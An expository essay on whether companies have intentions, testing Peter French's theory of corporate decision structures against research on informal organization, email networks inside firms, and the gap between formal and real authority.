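# Organization charts, actual decision-making and the intentions of companies

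## How a decision structure is said to give a company intentions

An organization chart is a diagram of a company's posts and of who reports to whom. Most companies also have written approval procedures and policies on the company's aims. On paper these settle who decides what, but practice can be quite different. Suppose a manufacturer's chart gives the choice of suppliers to the head of purchasing. For years she has signed whatever a senior engineer two levels below her recommends, because nobody else understands the parts, and sales staff who want a supplier dropped go straight to him. In *Seeing the Elephant*, an article that applies organization theory to business ethics, Metzger and Dalton (1996) note that expertise, or control over information and resources, can give someone more power than their post does.

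A gap like that between the chart and actual decision-making is usually a matter for managers. It also matters to philosophers when people say that the company itself, and not only some of its staff, intended something, such as to close a plant or deceive a regulator. People often talk this way, and often blame companies for what they are said to have intended. According to one well-known theory, such statements can be literally true because a company has a *decision structure*, which is an organization chart together with rules that mark certain decisions as the company's own. But the manufacturer seems to have two structures, the one in its files and the one it uses to choose suppliers, which raises the question of which, if either, determines what the company intends.

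The American philosopher Peter French first set out the theory in a 1979 article, "The Corporation as a Moral Person", and expanded it in the book *Collective and Corporate Responsibility* (1984). He called the structure a "corporate internal decision structure", or CID structure. His argument depends little on legal incorporation, which even a single person can obtain. Ouyang and Shiner (1995) point out in *Organizations and Agency* that French's subject is the business organization as a body of people working together.

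### Responsibility needs intention

French separates two senses of "responsible". In one, the word only identifies a cause, as when a loose slate is responsible for a cracked windscreen. In the other, somebody has a right to an answer. According to lecture notes on his essay *Corporate Moral Agency*, a contract, a promise, a hiring or an appointment can create such a right. To be answerable for an event, a party must have acted intentionally, and the event must have followed directly from that act. So a company can itself be answerable only if it sometimes intends what it does.

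Some of French's opponents agree that moral responsibility requires intention. One of them is Manuel Velasquez, who wrote the 1983 essay "Why Corporations Are Not Morally Responsible for Anything They Do". But he adds that a responsible agent must bring the act about by bodily movements under its own voluntary control, help to do so, or fail to prevent it, and a company has no body to move. Metzger and Dalton object that this writes human beings into the definition from the start. Their objection seems fair, but it shows only that Velasquez denies company intentions too quickly, not that companies have them.

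French needs an account of intention that does not involve the body, and he takes one from the philosopher Donald Davidson. For Davidson, a person is the agent of an event if and only if what the person did was intentional under at least one description. Suppose Jo empties a cup into the sink, not knowing that it holds a colleague's coffee. Jo intentionally poured away what was in the cup, but did not intentionally pour away the colleague's coffee. Both describe the same event, and Jo is its agent because the first describes something Jo meant to do.

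French's argument relies mainly on the point about descriptions. He claims that a single event, such as seven people voting in a room, can be described both as something individuals did and as something a company did. Ouyang and Shiner call this a weak notion of agency, meaning that it covers many more cases than the standard picture of a person acting deliberately. A company can have intentions in this sense without having an inner life.

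### What separates a company from a mob

French argues that a company's intentions can't just be those of its people added up, because then "there would be no way to distinguish between corporations and mobs". His 1984 book divides groups into aggregates and conglomerates, a distinction that Pfeiffer (1990) lays out and then attacks in *The Central Distinction in the Theory of Corporate Moral Personhood*. An *aggregate* is a collection of people that becomes a different collection whenever its membership changes. A mob is an aggregate, so to say that the mob lynched the suspect is to say that these particular people did, and blaming the mob is shorthand for blaming each of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a crowd that happens to form at a car accident. A *conglomerate*, such as a university, an army or Gulf Oil, survives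 as its members come and go.

According to French, conglomerates also have internal decision procedures, stricter standards of conduct than those outside, and defined roles that give some members power over others. He thinks aggregates have none of these features. He infers from them that a conglomerate can have an intent different from that of any of its members.

Pfeiffer doubts that companies and crowds can be separated so sharply. His counterexample is one of French's own aggregates, the neighbours who are said to have watched passively while Kitty Genovese was murdered in New York. Pfeiffer suggests that a woman on the second floor may have glanced up at a man on the third, seen that he was unmoved, and followed his example, and that one shout from the strongest man in the building might have sent everybody running. A group can have an unwritten decision procedure, and people who are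 thrown together even briefly can develop one. He concludes that companies differ from crowds only in degree.

The neighbours' glances are conjecture, as Pfeiffer more or less admits when he says that sociological investigation "might well" find such things. Still, he is surely right that writing is not what makes something a decision procedure. Even as he imagines them, however, the neighbours have no rule by which one person's choice counts as the *building's* choice. The man on the third floor influences what others do, but nothing makes his inaction their joint decision, and nobody could appeal to him to reverse it. If French's contrast survives, it is because of such rules, which are the second half of his decision structure.

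### The chart and the recognition rules

The first element is the organization chart, which French says supplies the "grammar of corporate decision-making" by setting out the posts, ranking them, and showing what each is responsible for. The lecture notes compare this to the pieces in chess, since players who know the pieces still need the rules for moving them. French calls the corresponding rules in a company *recognition rules*. These are the procedures and policies by which a decision counts as the company's and not merely as some employee's.

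Some recognition rules concern procedure. They can require, for instance, that a committee make certain decisions collectively and that a higher level then ratify them. Company law has rules of this kind. In one jurisdiction covered by Chambers' *Corporate Governance 2026*, board members must receive the information they need sufficiently in advance. If the papers arrive too late or contain too little information, the board's decision may be invalid, even if every director voted for it.

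Other recognition rules concern a decision's content. French holds that people inside a company recognize a decision as the company's partly by the policy it puts into effect. By policy he means the company's general "basic belief", a phrase he takes from G. C. Buzby, an executive of the Chilton Company, and he warns against confusing it with the company's public image. When an act fits established policy, French says, it is proper to describe it as done for the company's reasons, that is, as caused by a corporate desire coupled with a corporate belief. This applies to companies the usual philosophical account of a person's intentional act.

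Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Whoever is answerable for an event must have acted intentionally, under some description of the act.
2. When people in a company act in their posts, the same event can have two true descriptions: "executive X did y" and "company C did z".
3. The decision structure licenses the description in terms of the company when the act has come about by the right procedure and carries out the company's policy.
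4. The reasons for the act are then the company's reasons, whatever private reasons X may have had.
5. So companies sometimes act intentionally, and they can be answerable for what they do.

French went on to conclude that companies are full moral persons, a label he later gave up. That conclusion needs more than the five steps. The philosopher Patricia Werhane imagined Robotron, a company with a complete decision structure run entirely by robots and computers. She was willing to call it an intentional system but not a moral agent. Ouyang and Shiner reply that French never offered his thin kind of intention as enough for moral personhood. This is in tension with their own remark that he does so by the end of the article. Either way, Robotron does not undermine the claim about intentions, since Werhane grants it.

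### A board closes a plant

A bottle maker with four plants, for example, might have a written policy of closing any plant that misses its target for return on capital three years running. The head of operations proposes closures, the finance department checks the figures, a board of seven decides by majority, and the head of operations carries out the decision. According to the economists Fama and Jensen, organizations typically separate the people who start and carry out a decision from those who ratify and monitor it when the people who make decisions do not bear most of the financial risk. They explain this separation as a check on managers who handle other people's money, without reference to corporate intentions, but it is the kind of layered procedure French has in mind.

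One plant has missed its target for three years. The head of operations proposes closing it, mainly because its manager is a rival. The finance staff care only that the sums are right. Two directors on the board vote to close it because of the figures. A third votes with them in exchange for support on another matter, and a fourth because she trusts the chairman. Three vote against. The minutes record that the company will close the plant in the spring because it has failed to meet the required return.

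Only two of the seven directors voted for the recorded reason, and the man who started the process had a discreditable one. The motives of those involved included rivalry, trust, a favour owed, arithmetic and three objections. On French's account, the company's intention is still quite definite. Its policy supplies the desire (to have no plant that persistently earns too little), and the figures that the board accepted supply the belief (that this plant does). The vote was the authorized way of joining the two. French describes the work of the decision structure as a "subordination and synthesis" of the intentions and acts of individuals. The rivalry was subordinated in that it helped to cause the closure, but no recognition rule makes it one of the company's reasons.

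The decision also binds the three who voted against the closure. They must now treat it as settled and may have to help carry it out. Even if all four who voted for it retire before the spring, the plan stands until someone reverses it through an authorized procedure. Pfeiffer would question whether it is still the same company after enough departures. He imagines Gulf Oil retirees who shake their heads and say "It just isn't the same company". But it is still the same company in the ways that matter to workers waiting to hear whether they have jobs in April.

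Changing the details shows what each part of the structure contributes. If the same seven people agree over dinner that the plant should close, their attitudes may be exactly what they were in the boardroom, but the company has decided nothing. If the head of operations shuts down the furnaces on his own initiative, production stops, but the company has not decided to close the plant. If the board follows every procedure in order to sell a profitable plant to the chairman's brother at half its value, the decision may well bind the company in law, but because of its content, it is hard to call it something the company did for its own reasons under French's policy test.

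Michael Keeley, another critic of French, gives a reason to doubt that the example contains a company's intention at all. He distinguishes the goals people have *for* an organization, the goals *of* the organization, and the consequences of what its members jointly do. An observer can find out what the directors wanted and can see that the plant closed, but Keeley argues that the organization's own goals cannot be identified without falling back on what individuals intended. Metzger and Dalton answer that the fact that people have various goals for a company doesn't show that the company has none. That is correct, but it only leaves open the possibility that the company has goals. French answers more specifically that policy and procedure identify the company's goal. This works for the bottle maker as long as the policy on returns had something to do with the closure. If the chairman had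 settled the matter with the head of operations in advance, and the company secretary had then looked for a policy to put in the minutes, the recorded reason would have played no part in the decision.

### Official structure and working structure

The *official structure* of an organization consists of the posts, reporting lines, procedures and policies that it has written down or formally adopted. The *working structure* is the pattern of influence, routines and rules that actually produces its decisions. The two can be the same, as they are at the bottle maker if closures actually go from proposal to figures to vote and the target for returns affects the result.

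French's descriptions of the decision structure draw mostly on official materials, especially the organization chart. Metzger and Dalton object that he seems to assume that the chart always shows the real hierarchy, and they ask whether a decision is still "corporate" on his view when the real power lies elsewhere. The philosopher John Danley had raised a similar criticism. Several steps of French's argument require the structure to govern how decisions are actually made, so he cannot dismiss the objection as a detail about badly run firms.

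French says that a corporate desire and a corporate belief *caused* the act. A policy that nobody consults can't cause anything, so if nobody at the bottle maker consulted its target for returns, the target cannot be the reason that the plant closed. French's contrast between companies and mobs also depends on people following the decision structure. If everyone in a firm ignored the organization chart and did whatever the loudest person in the room wanted, it would be hard to say, by French's own standard, how the firm differed from a crowd.

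Thomas Donaldson went further, arguing that without employees and shareholders, a company's rules and policies are just items on pieces of paper, and can no more reveal an intention than the rules of a game can reveal what the game intends. Ouyang and Shiner think this objection doesn't apply to French, because Donaldson has full human intention in mind while French needs only Davidson's thin kind, for which decision structures and policies could plausibly supply the criteria. They are right about the difference, but even thin intention requires that a sentence of the form "the company did this intentionally" be true. A document cannot make it true by itself, because something must also have happened in the way the document describes.

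Replacing the official structure with the working one, while leaving the rest of the theory unchanged, raises a problem because not everything that influences a decision is part of how a company makes up its mind. A bad night's sleep or a rumour may influence a director's vote, for example. Even an accurate map of who influences whom does not do the job of recognition rules, which is to pick out, from everything that affects a decision, the acts and reasons that count as the company's.

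In the manufacturer example from the beginning, French's procedural test is met as long as the head of purchasing signs the orders, even though the engineer does the thinking. Suppose she stops signing them, the engineer places the orders himself, accounts pays the invoices, and nobody objects for five years. Under the official structure, the company has never decided to buy from these suppliers. This is an awkward result, because anyone who works there would say that it has, and that the way to get a supplier changed is to ask the engineer.

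## Informal organization and who works with whom

The manufacturer's sales staff started going to the engineer about suppliers without anyone planning it. Somebody tried it, it worked, and new staff picked up the habit from old ones. Before the 1930s, most writers on management overlooked such habits and offered principles for laying out posts and duties. Chester Barnard, the president of the telephone company New Jersey Bell, built a general theory of organizations that included them. Barnard's *The Functions of the Executive* (1971), first published in 1938, supplied much of the vocabulary that later researchers use.

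### Formal and informal organization

Barnard describes formal organization as cooperation that is "conscious, deliberate, purposeful". He defines it more strictly as a system of consciously coordinated activities of two or more people, who must be able to communicate, be willing to contribute and have a common purpose. This definition is very broad, and the management writer Lyndall Urwick complained that "boy kisses girl" would count as an organization.

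Barnard's definition of formal organization doesn't mention a chart, although later writers often use "formal" to mean "on the chart". If everyone left a firm for good but its written procedures remained, the firm would still have an official structure but no formal organization in Barnard's sense. Conversely, the sales staff and the engineer consciously coordinate to get better parts, so their arrangement could belong to the formal organization as he defines it, although no document provides for it. Anyone who cites him on the gap between chart and practice has to allow for this difference in terms.

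Barnard uses "informal organization" to mean people's personal contacts and dealings with one another and the groupings that grow out of them. In *The Theory of Informal Organization*, Isomura (2020) explains that, unlike formal organization, it has no common purpose, though it has common results, such as customs, mores and ways of talking. For example, people who regularly eat lunch together will probably come to share an opinion of a new finance director, even though that isn't why they meet.

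Barnard says informal organization has three functions inside a company. It carries communication, including doubts and rumours that people wouldn't put in a memo. It maintains cohesion by keeping people willing to contribute and keeping authority stable. It also protects personal integrity, meaning the self-respect and sense of choice of people who spend much of the day following instructions. He thinks formal and informal organization need each other. Formal organizations grow out of informal contact and create more of it by putting people to work side by side, and without it they would have trouble learning what was happening inside them.

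He also does not infer from people's titles who does the executive work. It "not infrequently occurs", he writes, that high officials known as executives perform few executive functions, while people lower down who are in positions of control do perform them. He was a practitioner who spent nearly forty years at the American Telephone & Telegraph Company (AT&T) and its subsidiaries, and he gives no figures for how often this happens. But if he is right, a philosopher who uses a company's chart to identify its decision-makers will include some people who decide little and miss some who decide a lot.

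### Why an order needs acceptance

On the ordinary view, authority runs down the chart from each post to the posts below it. Barnard turns this round and makes the authority of an order depend on the person who receives it. Suppose the head of operations at the bottle maker tells a night foreman to let the furnaces go cold. According to Barnard, the foreman can and will accept the order as authoritative only if four things are true at once:

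- he understands it;
- he believes, at the time, that it is consistent with the organization's purpose;
- he believes that it is compatible with his own interests as a whole;
- he is mentally and physically able to carry it out.

If a foreman's superior on the organization chart orders him to shut down the furnaces, and he keeps them lit because he thinks the superior, the head of operations, is trying to wreck the plant, then the order had no authority over him.

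A company would produce very little if everybody went through this list for every instruction. People mostly just comply, which Barnard explains by a "zone of indifference", the range of orders that a person accepts without consciously questioning their authority. The more the rewards of belonging to the organization exceed the burdens, the wider the zone. A well-paid foreman who likes his work may accept a change of shift without a thought, while one who is about to quit may object to being asked to sweep up. Colleagues help keep the zone stable, because they depend on the organization running and so have reason to disapprove of someone who makes trouble over a routine order.

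People also give weight to orders from someone in a high post, more or less regardless of that person's ability. Barnard calls this authority of position. Authority of leadership comes from ability and does not depend on the person's post. When one person has both, others will accept orders from that person far outside the usual range. At the manufacturer, the head of purchasing has authority of position and the engineer has authority of leadership, at least on questions about parts.

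Critics have complained that this theory of power from the bottom up ignores the way bosses sometimes force people to do things. Barnard has a partial answer, since a foreman who obeys for fear of dismissal does judge that obeying is in his interest. But this answer makes "acceptance" cover two different attitudes. One foreman may close his furnaces because he thinks the head of operations has the right to order it, while another sees no such right but obeys because he has a mortgage to pay. Only the first treats the order as a decision of the company. *Incorporating the contrary*, a critical study of Barnard's sociology, raises a suspicion of the opposite bias, arguing that he draws his distinctions to legitimate the dominance of formal organization in society.

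On Barnard's account, authority depends on acceptance, so an organization chart cannot create it alone. This is less of a problem for Peter French's theory than it seems, because the zone of indifference also explains why charts usually work. Most orders from most posts fall inside it. A chart can therefore be a perfectly good guide to authority in a company, as long as the people below each post keep accepting its orders.

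Critics also often call Barnard too functionalist, meaning that he tends to explain informal groups by how they benefit the organization. *The Functions of the Executive by Chester Irving Barnard* (Theilmann, 2022) mentions this among the limitations of Barnard's book. A study of factory workers that ended six years before the book appeared had already found a group that was less beneficial to its employer.

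### The Bank Wiring Observation Room

The Hawthorne Works in Cicero, Illinois, belonged to Western Electric, which made telephone equipment for AT&T. Harvard researchers and company staff ran studies there between 1924 and 1932. According to an EBSCO overview, they originally wanted to find out what determines workers' output. Barnard had no direct part in the studies, but he knew Elton Mayo and the other Harvard people involved.

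The last study, in the Bank Wiring Observation Room, ran from November 1931 to May 1932. F. J. Roethlisberger of Harvard and William Dickson of Western Electric described it in *Management and the Worker* (1939). The researchers moved fourteen men into a separate room. Nine wiremen attached wires to the terminals of telephone switches, three soldermen soldered the wires in place, and the other two men were inspectors. An observer sat in the room taking notes, and an interviewer talked to the men elsewhere. Otherwise the researchers tried to leave the job as it was.

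The company paid the men under a group piecework scheme, so each man gained a little from everyone's extra output. Management expected this to make them work fast and put pressure on anyone who was slow. But the men considered a proper day's work to be two finished units, or "equipments", which came to 6,000 or 6,600 connections depending on the type. The company's target was 7,312. Many of the men slowed down or stopped once they had done what they thought was enough.

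The men enforced their limit on output. They called a man who did too much a "rate-buster", one who did too little a "chiseler", and one who told a supervisor something that could hurt the others a "squealer". Offenders could expect ridicule or a hard punch on the upper arm, which the men called "binging". When the interviewer asked about the limit, the men usually said that if they produced more, the company would cut the rate or lay somebody off.

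They also broke other official rules. Wiremen and soldermen were not supposed to trade jobs, but they did, usually because a wireman wanted a change. The men also evened out their production reports by holding back some of a good day's work and reporting it on a bad one. The group chief, their immediate supervisor, knew about all this and allowed it. A manager who relied on the records would therefore have been wrong about who had soldered some of the switches and how much some wiremen had done on a given day.

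The official division of labour still shaped the men's informal group, even while they were breaking some of the rules that went with it. The two cliques formed roughly at the front and the back of the room, where the company had put men working on different types of equipment, and the wiremen looked down on the soldermen, whose job the company ranked lower.

The Hawthorne research has been heavily criticized, mostly for the earlier experiments, especially the one on a small group of women who assembled relays. Their output rose, and later writers took this as evidence of a "Hawthorne effect", in which people work harder because researchers are paying attention to them. Statisticians who reanalyzed the relay records found little evidence of such an effect, and some attributed much of the rise to discipline by managers and to the Depression. The bank wiring study doesn't depend on the Hawthorne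 effect and if anything counts against it. According to *Relay Assembly Test Room* (2009), a blog article on the studies, the men's productivity did not change while they were being watched, partly because they had an implicit understanding about a fair quota.

A better objection to this study is that it covers fourteen men in one factory in the worst years of the Depression, when any worker might reasonably fear that working faster would get him laid off. Roethlisberger and Dickson gave this motive less weight than the group's sentiments and social standing. The men themselves gave it as their reason, and critics have found it perfectly sensible. But both sides accept that the men enforced a limit on output.

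The norm affected how many switches Western Electric made, but nobody in the room thought that two equipments a day was the company's target. It was the men's target, and they hid it from the company as well as they could. The study therefore seems to pose little problem for French, because it is good evidence that an informal group can control how people carry out a company's decisions but hardly any evidence about who makes those decisions. The group chief is a harder case, because he held an official post and knowingly let the men trade jobs. One could say either that he was failing to enforce the company's rule or that the company no longer had that rule in that room.

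### How far the chart predicts contact

The Hawthorne observer could watch only fourteen people, but email servers record who writes to whom in companies thousands of times that size. Researchers can compare these records with the organization chart. If the informal organization had little to do with the chart, people would write to colleagues in distant departments about as often as to those in their own.

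In *Discretion Within Constraint*, Kleinbaum, Stuart and Tushman (2013) studied a large American information technology company that they call BigCo. It had 29 product divisions and assigned every employee to one of 13 job functions, such as sales or finance. The company gave them email records for 30,328 employees from September to December 2006, with the text of the messages removed. The records contained 114 million communications, counting each pair of sender and recipient separately. The researchers removed mass mailings, defined as messages with more than four recipients, along with blind copies and direct exchanges with administrative assistants, which left 13 million communications.

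For their main analysis they drew a sample of 15,240 people who matched the company's American workforce in rank, function and unit. These people form about 116 million possible pairs, and fewer than one pair in 200 exchanged any email at all. Of those that did, 59% were in the same business unit, compared with 17% of all pairs. Kleinbaum and colleagues then estimated how much each kind of shared membership mattered when the others were held constant:

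| What two employees share | Email compared with otherwise similar pairs who do not share it |
|---|---|
| Business unit | 6.18 times as much |
| Job function | 2.13 times as much |
| Job function and subfunction | 6.84 times as much |
| Office building | 8.61 times as much as a pair at the average distance of 1,026 miles |

The figure for buildings is interesting because an organization chart doesn't usually show where people sit. But the company still largely decides where they sit, so the figure is weak evidence that spontaneous friendships shape who works with whom.

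People have some choice about whom they write to within these boundaries. Pairs of the same sex exchanged 24% more email than mixed pairs, an effect that came entirely from women writing to women. The same-sex effect was 22% stronger among people in the same business unit and 71% stronger among people in the same office. Kleinbaum and colleagues conclude that the company's structure largely determines the group of people an employee deals with, and that personal preference operates mainly within that group. This seems to fit Barnard's view of how closely the two kinds of organization are connected.

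*Communication network dynamics in a large organizational hierarchy* (Josephs, Peng and Crawford, 2022), a second study, matched monthly email counts from May 2019 to the reporting lines of about 197,000 employees at a software company. An NC State press release, *Teams Forge Communication Shortcuts Across Large Organizations to Keep Information Flowing*, makes clear that the company was Microsoft. The study divided the company into 88 teams, each made up of everyone below a manager two steps from the chief executive. On average, 9.1% of the possible pairs within a team had exchanged at least one email that month, compared with 0.2% of the possible pairs between teams.

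Even so, all but one of the 88 teams had more email links to people outside the team than inside it. A colleague down the corridor is much more likely to write to you than any one stranger in another division, but there are far more strangers. When Josephs and colleagues counted messages instead of links, the balance shifted to insiders in 21 of the teams, which suggests that many of the outside links carry little traffic.

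They also tested whether they could reconstruct the chart from the email. Two published methods are designed to recover a hierarchy from communication data. One assumes that contact falls off steadily with distance in the hierarchy, and the other assumes that people avoid initiating contact with those below them. Neither did consistently better than a simple baseline, partly because people far apart in rank wrote to each other more than a steady decline would predict. In the press release, Josephs calls such links "shortcuts across the hierarchy", through which information can travel faster than it would along the reporting lines.

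So the chart is a good guide to which pairs of people are likely to be in contact, but these methods could not reconstruct the chart from the contacts alone. The failure may partly be due to technique. Unlike Kleinbaum and colleagues, Josephs and colleagues could not remove mass mailings from their data. They also could not match 11% of employees across the two sets of records.

It is also unclear how much of the pattern the chart causes. Companies tend to put people in the same unit because they already need to work together, so we would expect a strong association between units and email even if redrawing the chart changed nobody's habits. Somewhat better evidence that official decisions affect contact comes from a study of workplace social media. *The Effects of Enterprise Social Media on Communication Networks* (Horta Ribeiro, Shapiro and Suri, 2025) compared 99 companies that suddenly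 started using Engage, Microsoft's internal social network, with companies in the sample that had not started yet. Over the next 20 weeks, the number of ties between employees rose by 7.8% on average, counting email and instant messages as well as the new platform. Nearly all of the increase came from one-to-many communication, while one-to-one contact rose by a statistically insignificant 1.6%. But the number of pairs in which information passed both ways rose by 6.2%, so management's decision created some two-way contact as well as a bigger audience for broadcasts.

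One can't safely generalize from BigCo and Microsoft to other companies. In a talk, *Informal Social Networks in Firms*, Abigail Jacobs pointed out that nobody had yet described such networks across many firms. *A Large-Scale Comparative Study of Informal Social Networks in Firms* (Jacobs and Watts 2021) does so, using 1.8 billion messages sent by 1.4 million users at 65 publicly traded American firms. The networks differed widely on every characteristic measured. Size accounted for some of the variation, and firms spread over more places had more centralized networks, but there was no clear connection between a firm's network and its age, industry or performance. This is a reason to be wary of consultants who promise to improve results by changing the informal network. The variation between firms also means that a philosopher can't assume that the informal organization has a standard shape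 that could replace the chart.

### Contact is not control

Management writers often claim that informal networks do more than carry messages. Krackhardt and Hanson, in a passage that Josephs and colleagues quote, compare the formal organization to a company's skeleton and the informal one to a central nervous system "driving the collective thought processes" of its units. If that were literally true, French would be wrong about where a company's mind is located. But counting emails can't establish this claim, because it is about how companies reach decisions.

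These studies come closest when they compare people's rank with their place in the network. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues did this for Microsoft's own staff, using communications from June 2022 to January 2023. They measured each person's centrality with PageRank, a score that is higher when many people read what someone writes, especially if those readers are themselves central. They found only a weak rank correlation, of 0.27, between centrality in email and the number of people below someone in the hierarchy. (A correlation of 1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly, and 0 that they were unrelated.) The correlation was 0.25 for instant messages and practically zero for Engage. Of the top 5% of employees by centrality in email, 72% had no subordinates.

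Managers were probably overrepresented among the most central people, even though 72% of those people had no subordinates. Everyone but the chief executive has one boss, so if managers have five direct reports on average, about one employee in five is a manager and 80% have nobody under them. Managers would be underrepresented only if they averaged fewer than about 3.6 direct reports, which would be unusually few for a large company. This fits what Josephs and colleagues saw in the same company three years earlier, when people nearer the top had more email contacts on average and were more likely to get replies.

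Centrality of this kind measures how widely people read someone's messages. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues call it influence, but say they did not explore the nature of the ties. Someone who sends out the canteen menu could score very well. An executive's assistant may correspond with many people without making any important decisions, which is perhaps why Kleinbaum and colleagues left direct exchanges with assistants out of their data. Email data also misses decisions made aloud in meetings, such as a director cancelling a project. *Matter Over Mind?*, an article in favour of using electronic data to study organizations, concedes that sociologists often need to know the type, content and relevance of a relationship, and that smaller surveys may be a better way to find out.

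If researchers had the manufacturer's email, they would see many messages from the sales staff to the engineer and a steady exchange between him and the head of purchasing. They would see much the same if he only checked the specifications and she chose the supplier herself. To tell the two cases apart, they would need to know whether she ever overruled him when they preferred different suppliers, and whether she was in a position to, given that she didn't understand the parts. People with the same correspondence can therefore differ greatly in real authority, meaning effective control over which decision is made.

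## Formal authority and real authority

If the head of purchasing and the engineer wanted different suppliers, everyone at the manufacturer would agree that the choice was hers. She has *formal authority*, the recognized right to make a decision. She may still lack *real authority*, because she can't judge the parts and always chooses the supplier he wants. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, built an economic model around this distinction. They consider the gap common, and it can occur at several levels of one company. Shareholders have limited control over the directors, top executives may dominate the directors, and those executives often rubber-stamp whatever projects the divisions send them.

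A person's place on the organization chart is an imperfect guide to their formal authority. According to *Readings in Global Organization Design*, someone who appears above another person on a chart may be that person's boss, may have some weaker kind of authority, or may simply earn more. Aghion and Tirole write that a right to decide can come from a contract, a corporate charter, the law or custom. If the engineer has placed the orders himself for five years and nobody has objected, he may have acquired formal authority over suppliers by custom, although no document mentions it.

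### Control and advice

Many things can influence a decision without controlling it. Suppose the engineer explains why one supplier's valves will last longer, and the head of purchasing understands the explanation, is convinced and signs the order. He has influenced her, but she would have chosen differently if his reasons had been bad. If she can't understand the explanation and signs anyway, his recommendation determines the choice, and he has real authority over it.

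An engineer whose superior has never overruled him doesn't necessarily have real authority, because, as Aghion and Tirole point out, people who expect a refusal may not make the proposal. If he has spent years proposing only what she already likes, he has very little real authority.

*How do power bases work in organizational life?*, from the textbook publisher OpenStax, defines power as the capacity to secure compliance and authority as the right to seek it. By those definitions, real authority is a kind of power, because it doesn't include a right to anything, despite its name. But much power falls short of real authority. A clerk who can hold up any order by losing the invoice has power over purchasing, but he can't pick the supplier. Someone outside the company can also have real authority, such as the "shadow director" of company law, whose instructions the official directors habitually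 follow.

### Influence at the Milo plant

Melville Dalton's *Men Who Manage* (2017), first published in 1959, is a sociologist's study of four firms in an industrial region of the central United States. Dalton had worked in two of them, and his jobs, fieldwork and return visits spanned more than a decade. One of the firms, which he calls Milo, was a factory with about 8,000 employees. Dalton notes that near the bottom of its official chart, more than 100 marginal members of management were indistinguishable from 93 salaried foremen.

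Dalton drew a second chart, which ranked Milo's key managers by their unofficial influence. He relied on the judgment of people who had worked closely with the managers, and he challenged rankings that didn't fit what he had seen himself. The assistant plant manager, whom he calls Hardy, turned out to be much more powerful than his title suggested. Hardy's superior, Stevens, would open a meeting with a few remarks and then let Hardy run it.

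Rankings like these measure a reputation for influence, which may not match control over decisions. Stevens could have settled the important questions with Hardy beforehand and left him to do the talking. A single rank also hides differences between subjects, since a manager might control hiring and have no say over equipment. And Dalton could make such a chart only at Milo, so he had nothing to compare it with. Aghion and Tirole suggest other ways to measure real authority, such as counting how often superiors overrule people, checking whom the decisions benefit, and finding out whom everybody in the organization courts. They admit that all of these measures need more careful attention than they give them.

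A dispute over maintenance at Milo reveals more than the chart does, because it shows what happened when people wanted different things. *Un caso de presión en mantenimiento*, a Spanish summary of Dalton's account, describes the dispute. The maintenance department was officially responsible for allocating maintenance money and jobs, but production executives pressed it for favours. The forceful ones got more than their fair share, while quieter colleagues built up a backlog of unfilled orders. The plant then created a new department to control the work impartially, and put it in a separate building so that nobody could pressure its staff. The quieter executives began to clear their backlogs, but the forceful ones attacked the new department as bureaucratic, slow and bad at estimating costs, and the plant eventually abolished it.

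Head office then tried to impose its own control on purchases of spare parts. It asked for a list of all parts costing $500 or more and created two executive posts at Milo to run the scheme. To make the change easier to accept, it let Milo's top managers suggest candidates. They named two people whom the plant considered mediocre, and both got the jobs. When head office sent inspectors to make surprise counts of the stock, the two always made sure the storeroom knew in advance, so the counts came out close to the reported figures. Executives who had been fighting one another over maintenance now cooperated to keep head office at a distance.

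The forceful executives strongly influenced maintenance, but it isn't clear that they controlled particular decisions. The appointments are a better example of real authority. Head office had the right to reject the candidates but apparently knew too little about them to use it, so the managers it wanted to control chose their own controllers. Head office kept some control because the reports it received, though inaccurate, were good enough for planning.

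### Why a superior approves what she can't judge

Aghion and Tirole's model explains how a superior who is free to refuse proposals can end up approving most of them. She has formal authority to choose among at least three projects, which at first look identical to her and her subordinate. Each of them would benefit most from a particular project, but has to investigate to find out which one. At least one project would be so bad for each of them that neither would choose blindly.

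The superior investigates, and with probability E she learns what every project is worth. Otherwise she learns nothing. The subordinate investigates separately and learns the same things with probability e. If she is informed, she picks her favourite, whatever he recommends. If only he is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because on average it is worth something to her, while a project picked at random might be a disaster. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

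| Who knows what the projects are worth | What happens | Probability | If E = 0.2 and e = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The superior, whether or not the subordinate does | The superior's favourite goes ahead | E | 20% |
| Only the subordinate | The subordinate's favourite goes ahead | (1 − E)e | 56% |
| Neither | No project goes ahead | (1 − E)(1 − e) | 24% |

With these numbers the subordinate decides almost three times as often as the superior, even though an organization chart would show the superior in charge every time. This doesn't necessarily hurt the superior. In a simple version of the model, only two projects are worth considering, the subordinate's favorite and the superior's, and they are the same project with probability α. If α is 0.6, then in 33.6% of all cases the subordinate picks the project the superior would have picked, and in 22.4% a different one.

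Suppose her own favourite would earn her 100 and the subordinate's favourite would earn her 60 on average. If she approves his proposals when she hasn't checked them herself, she can expect 0.2 × 100 + 0.56 × 60 = 53.6, before subtracting the cost of her time. If she refuses, she can expect only 20. So even a superior who knows that her subordinate is serving his own interests can do much better by approving his proposals unchecked.

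She could try to learn more instead, but that discourages him, because he gains less from finding a good project if she is likely to overrule him. In the model, he keeps investigating until the extra cost of raising e a little further equals (1 − E)b, where b is what his favourite project is worth to him. Suppose this makes his chance of being informed proportional to 1 − E. If she doubles E to 0.4, then e falls from 0.7 to 0.525. Her expected return rises by 5.3, from 53.6 to 58.9, but it would have risen by 11.6 if he had kept trying as hard as before. If the extra investigation costs her more than 5.3, she is better off keeping E at 0.2. If his favourite is worth 90 to her instead of 60, doubling E lowers her expected return from 70.4 to about 68.4, even if the extra investigation costs her nothing.

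Aghion and Tirole think a superior can benefit from having too much to do. A superior with many subordinates can't check everything, and they know it, so they have a reason to come up with proposals. She could promise not to supervise them, but they would have no reason to believe her. Urgency also gives a subordinate more real authority, because his superior has less time to investigate before she must accept or reject his proposal. Paying him for results does too, because he is then more likely to find a project and she has less reason to check it.

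If a manager wants still more initiative from a subordinate, she can give him formal authority too. She then can't overrule him even when she knows better. But she may keep some real authority over the decision, because if she is informed and he isn't, he will follow her suggestion.

A superior who rarely intervenes may still have all her real authority. Sometimes she knows that her subordinate has chosen badly but lets it go, because the matter is minor and she wants a reputation for not meddling. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from rubber-stamping, because she had good grounds to overrule him and decided not to.

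This theory isn't based on measurements, and real people are seldom fully informed or completely ignorant. But it does show that a sensible superior may prefer a large gap between formal and real authority, so such a gap needn't be a sign of weakness or deceit.

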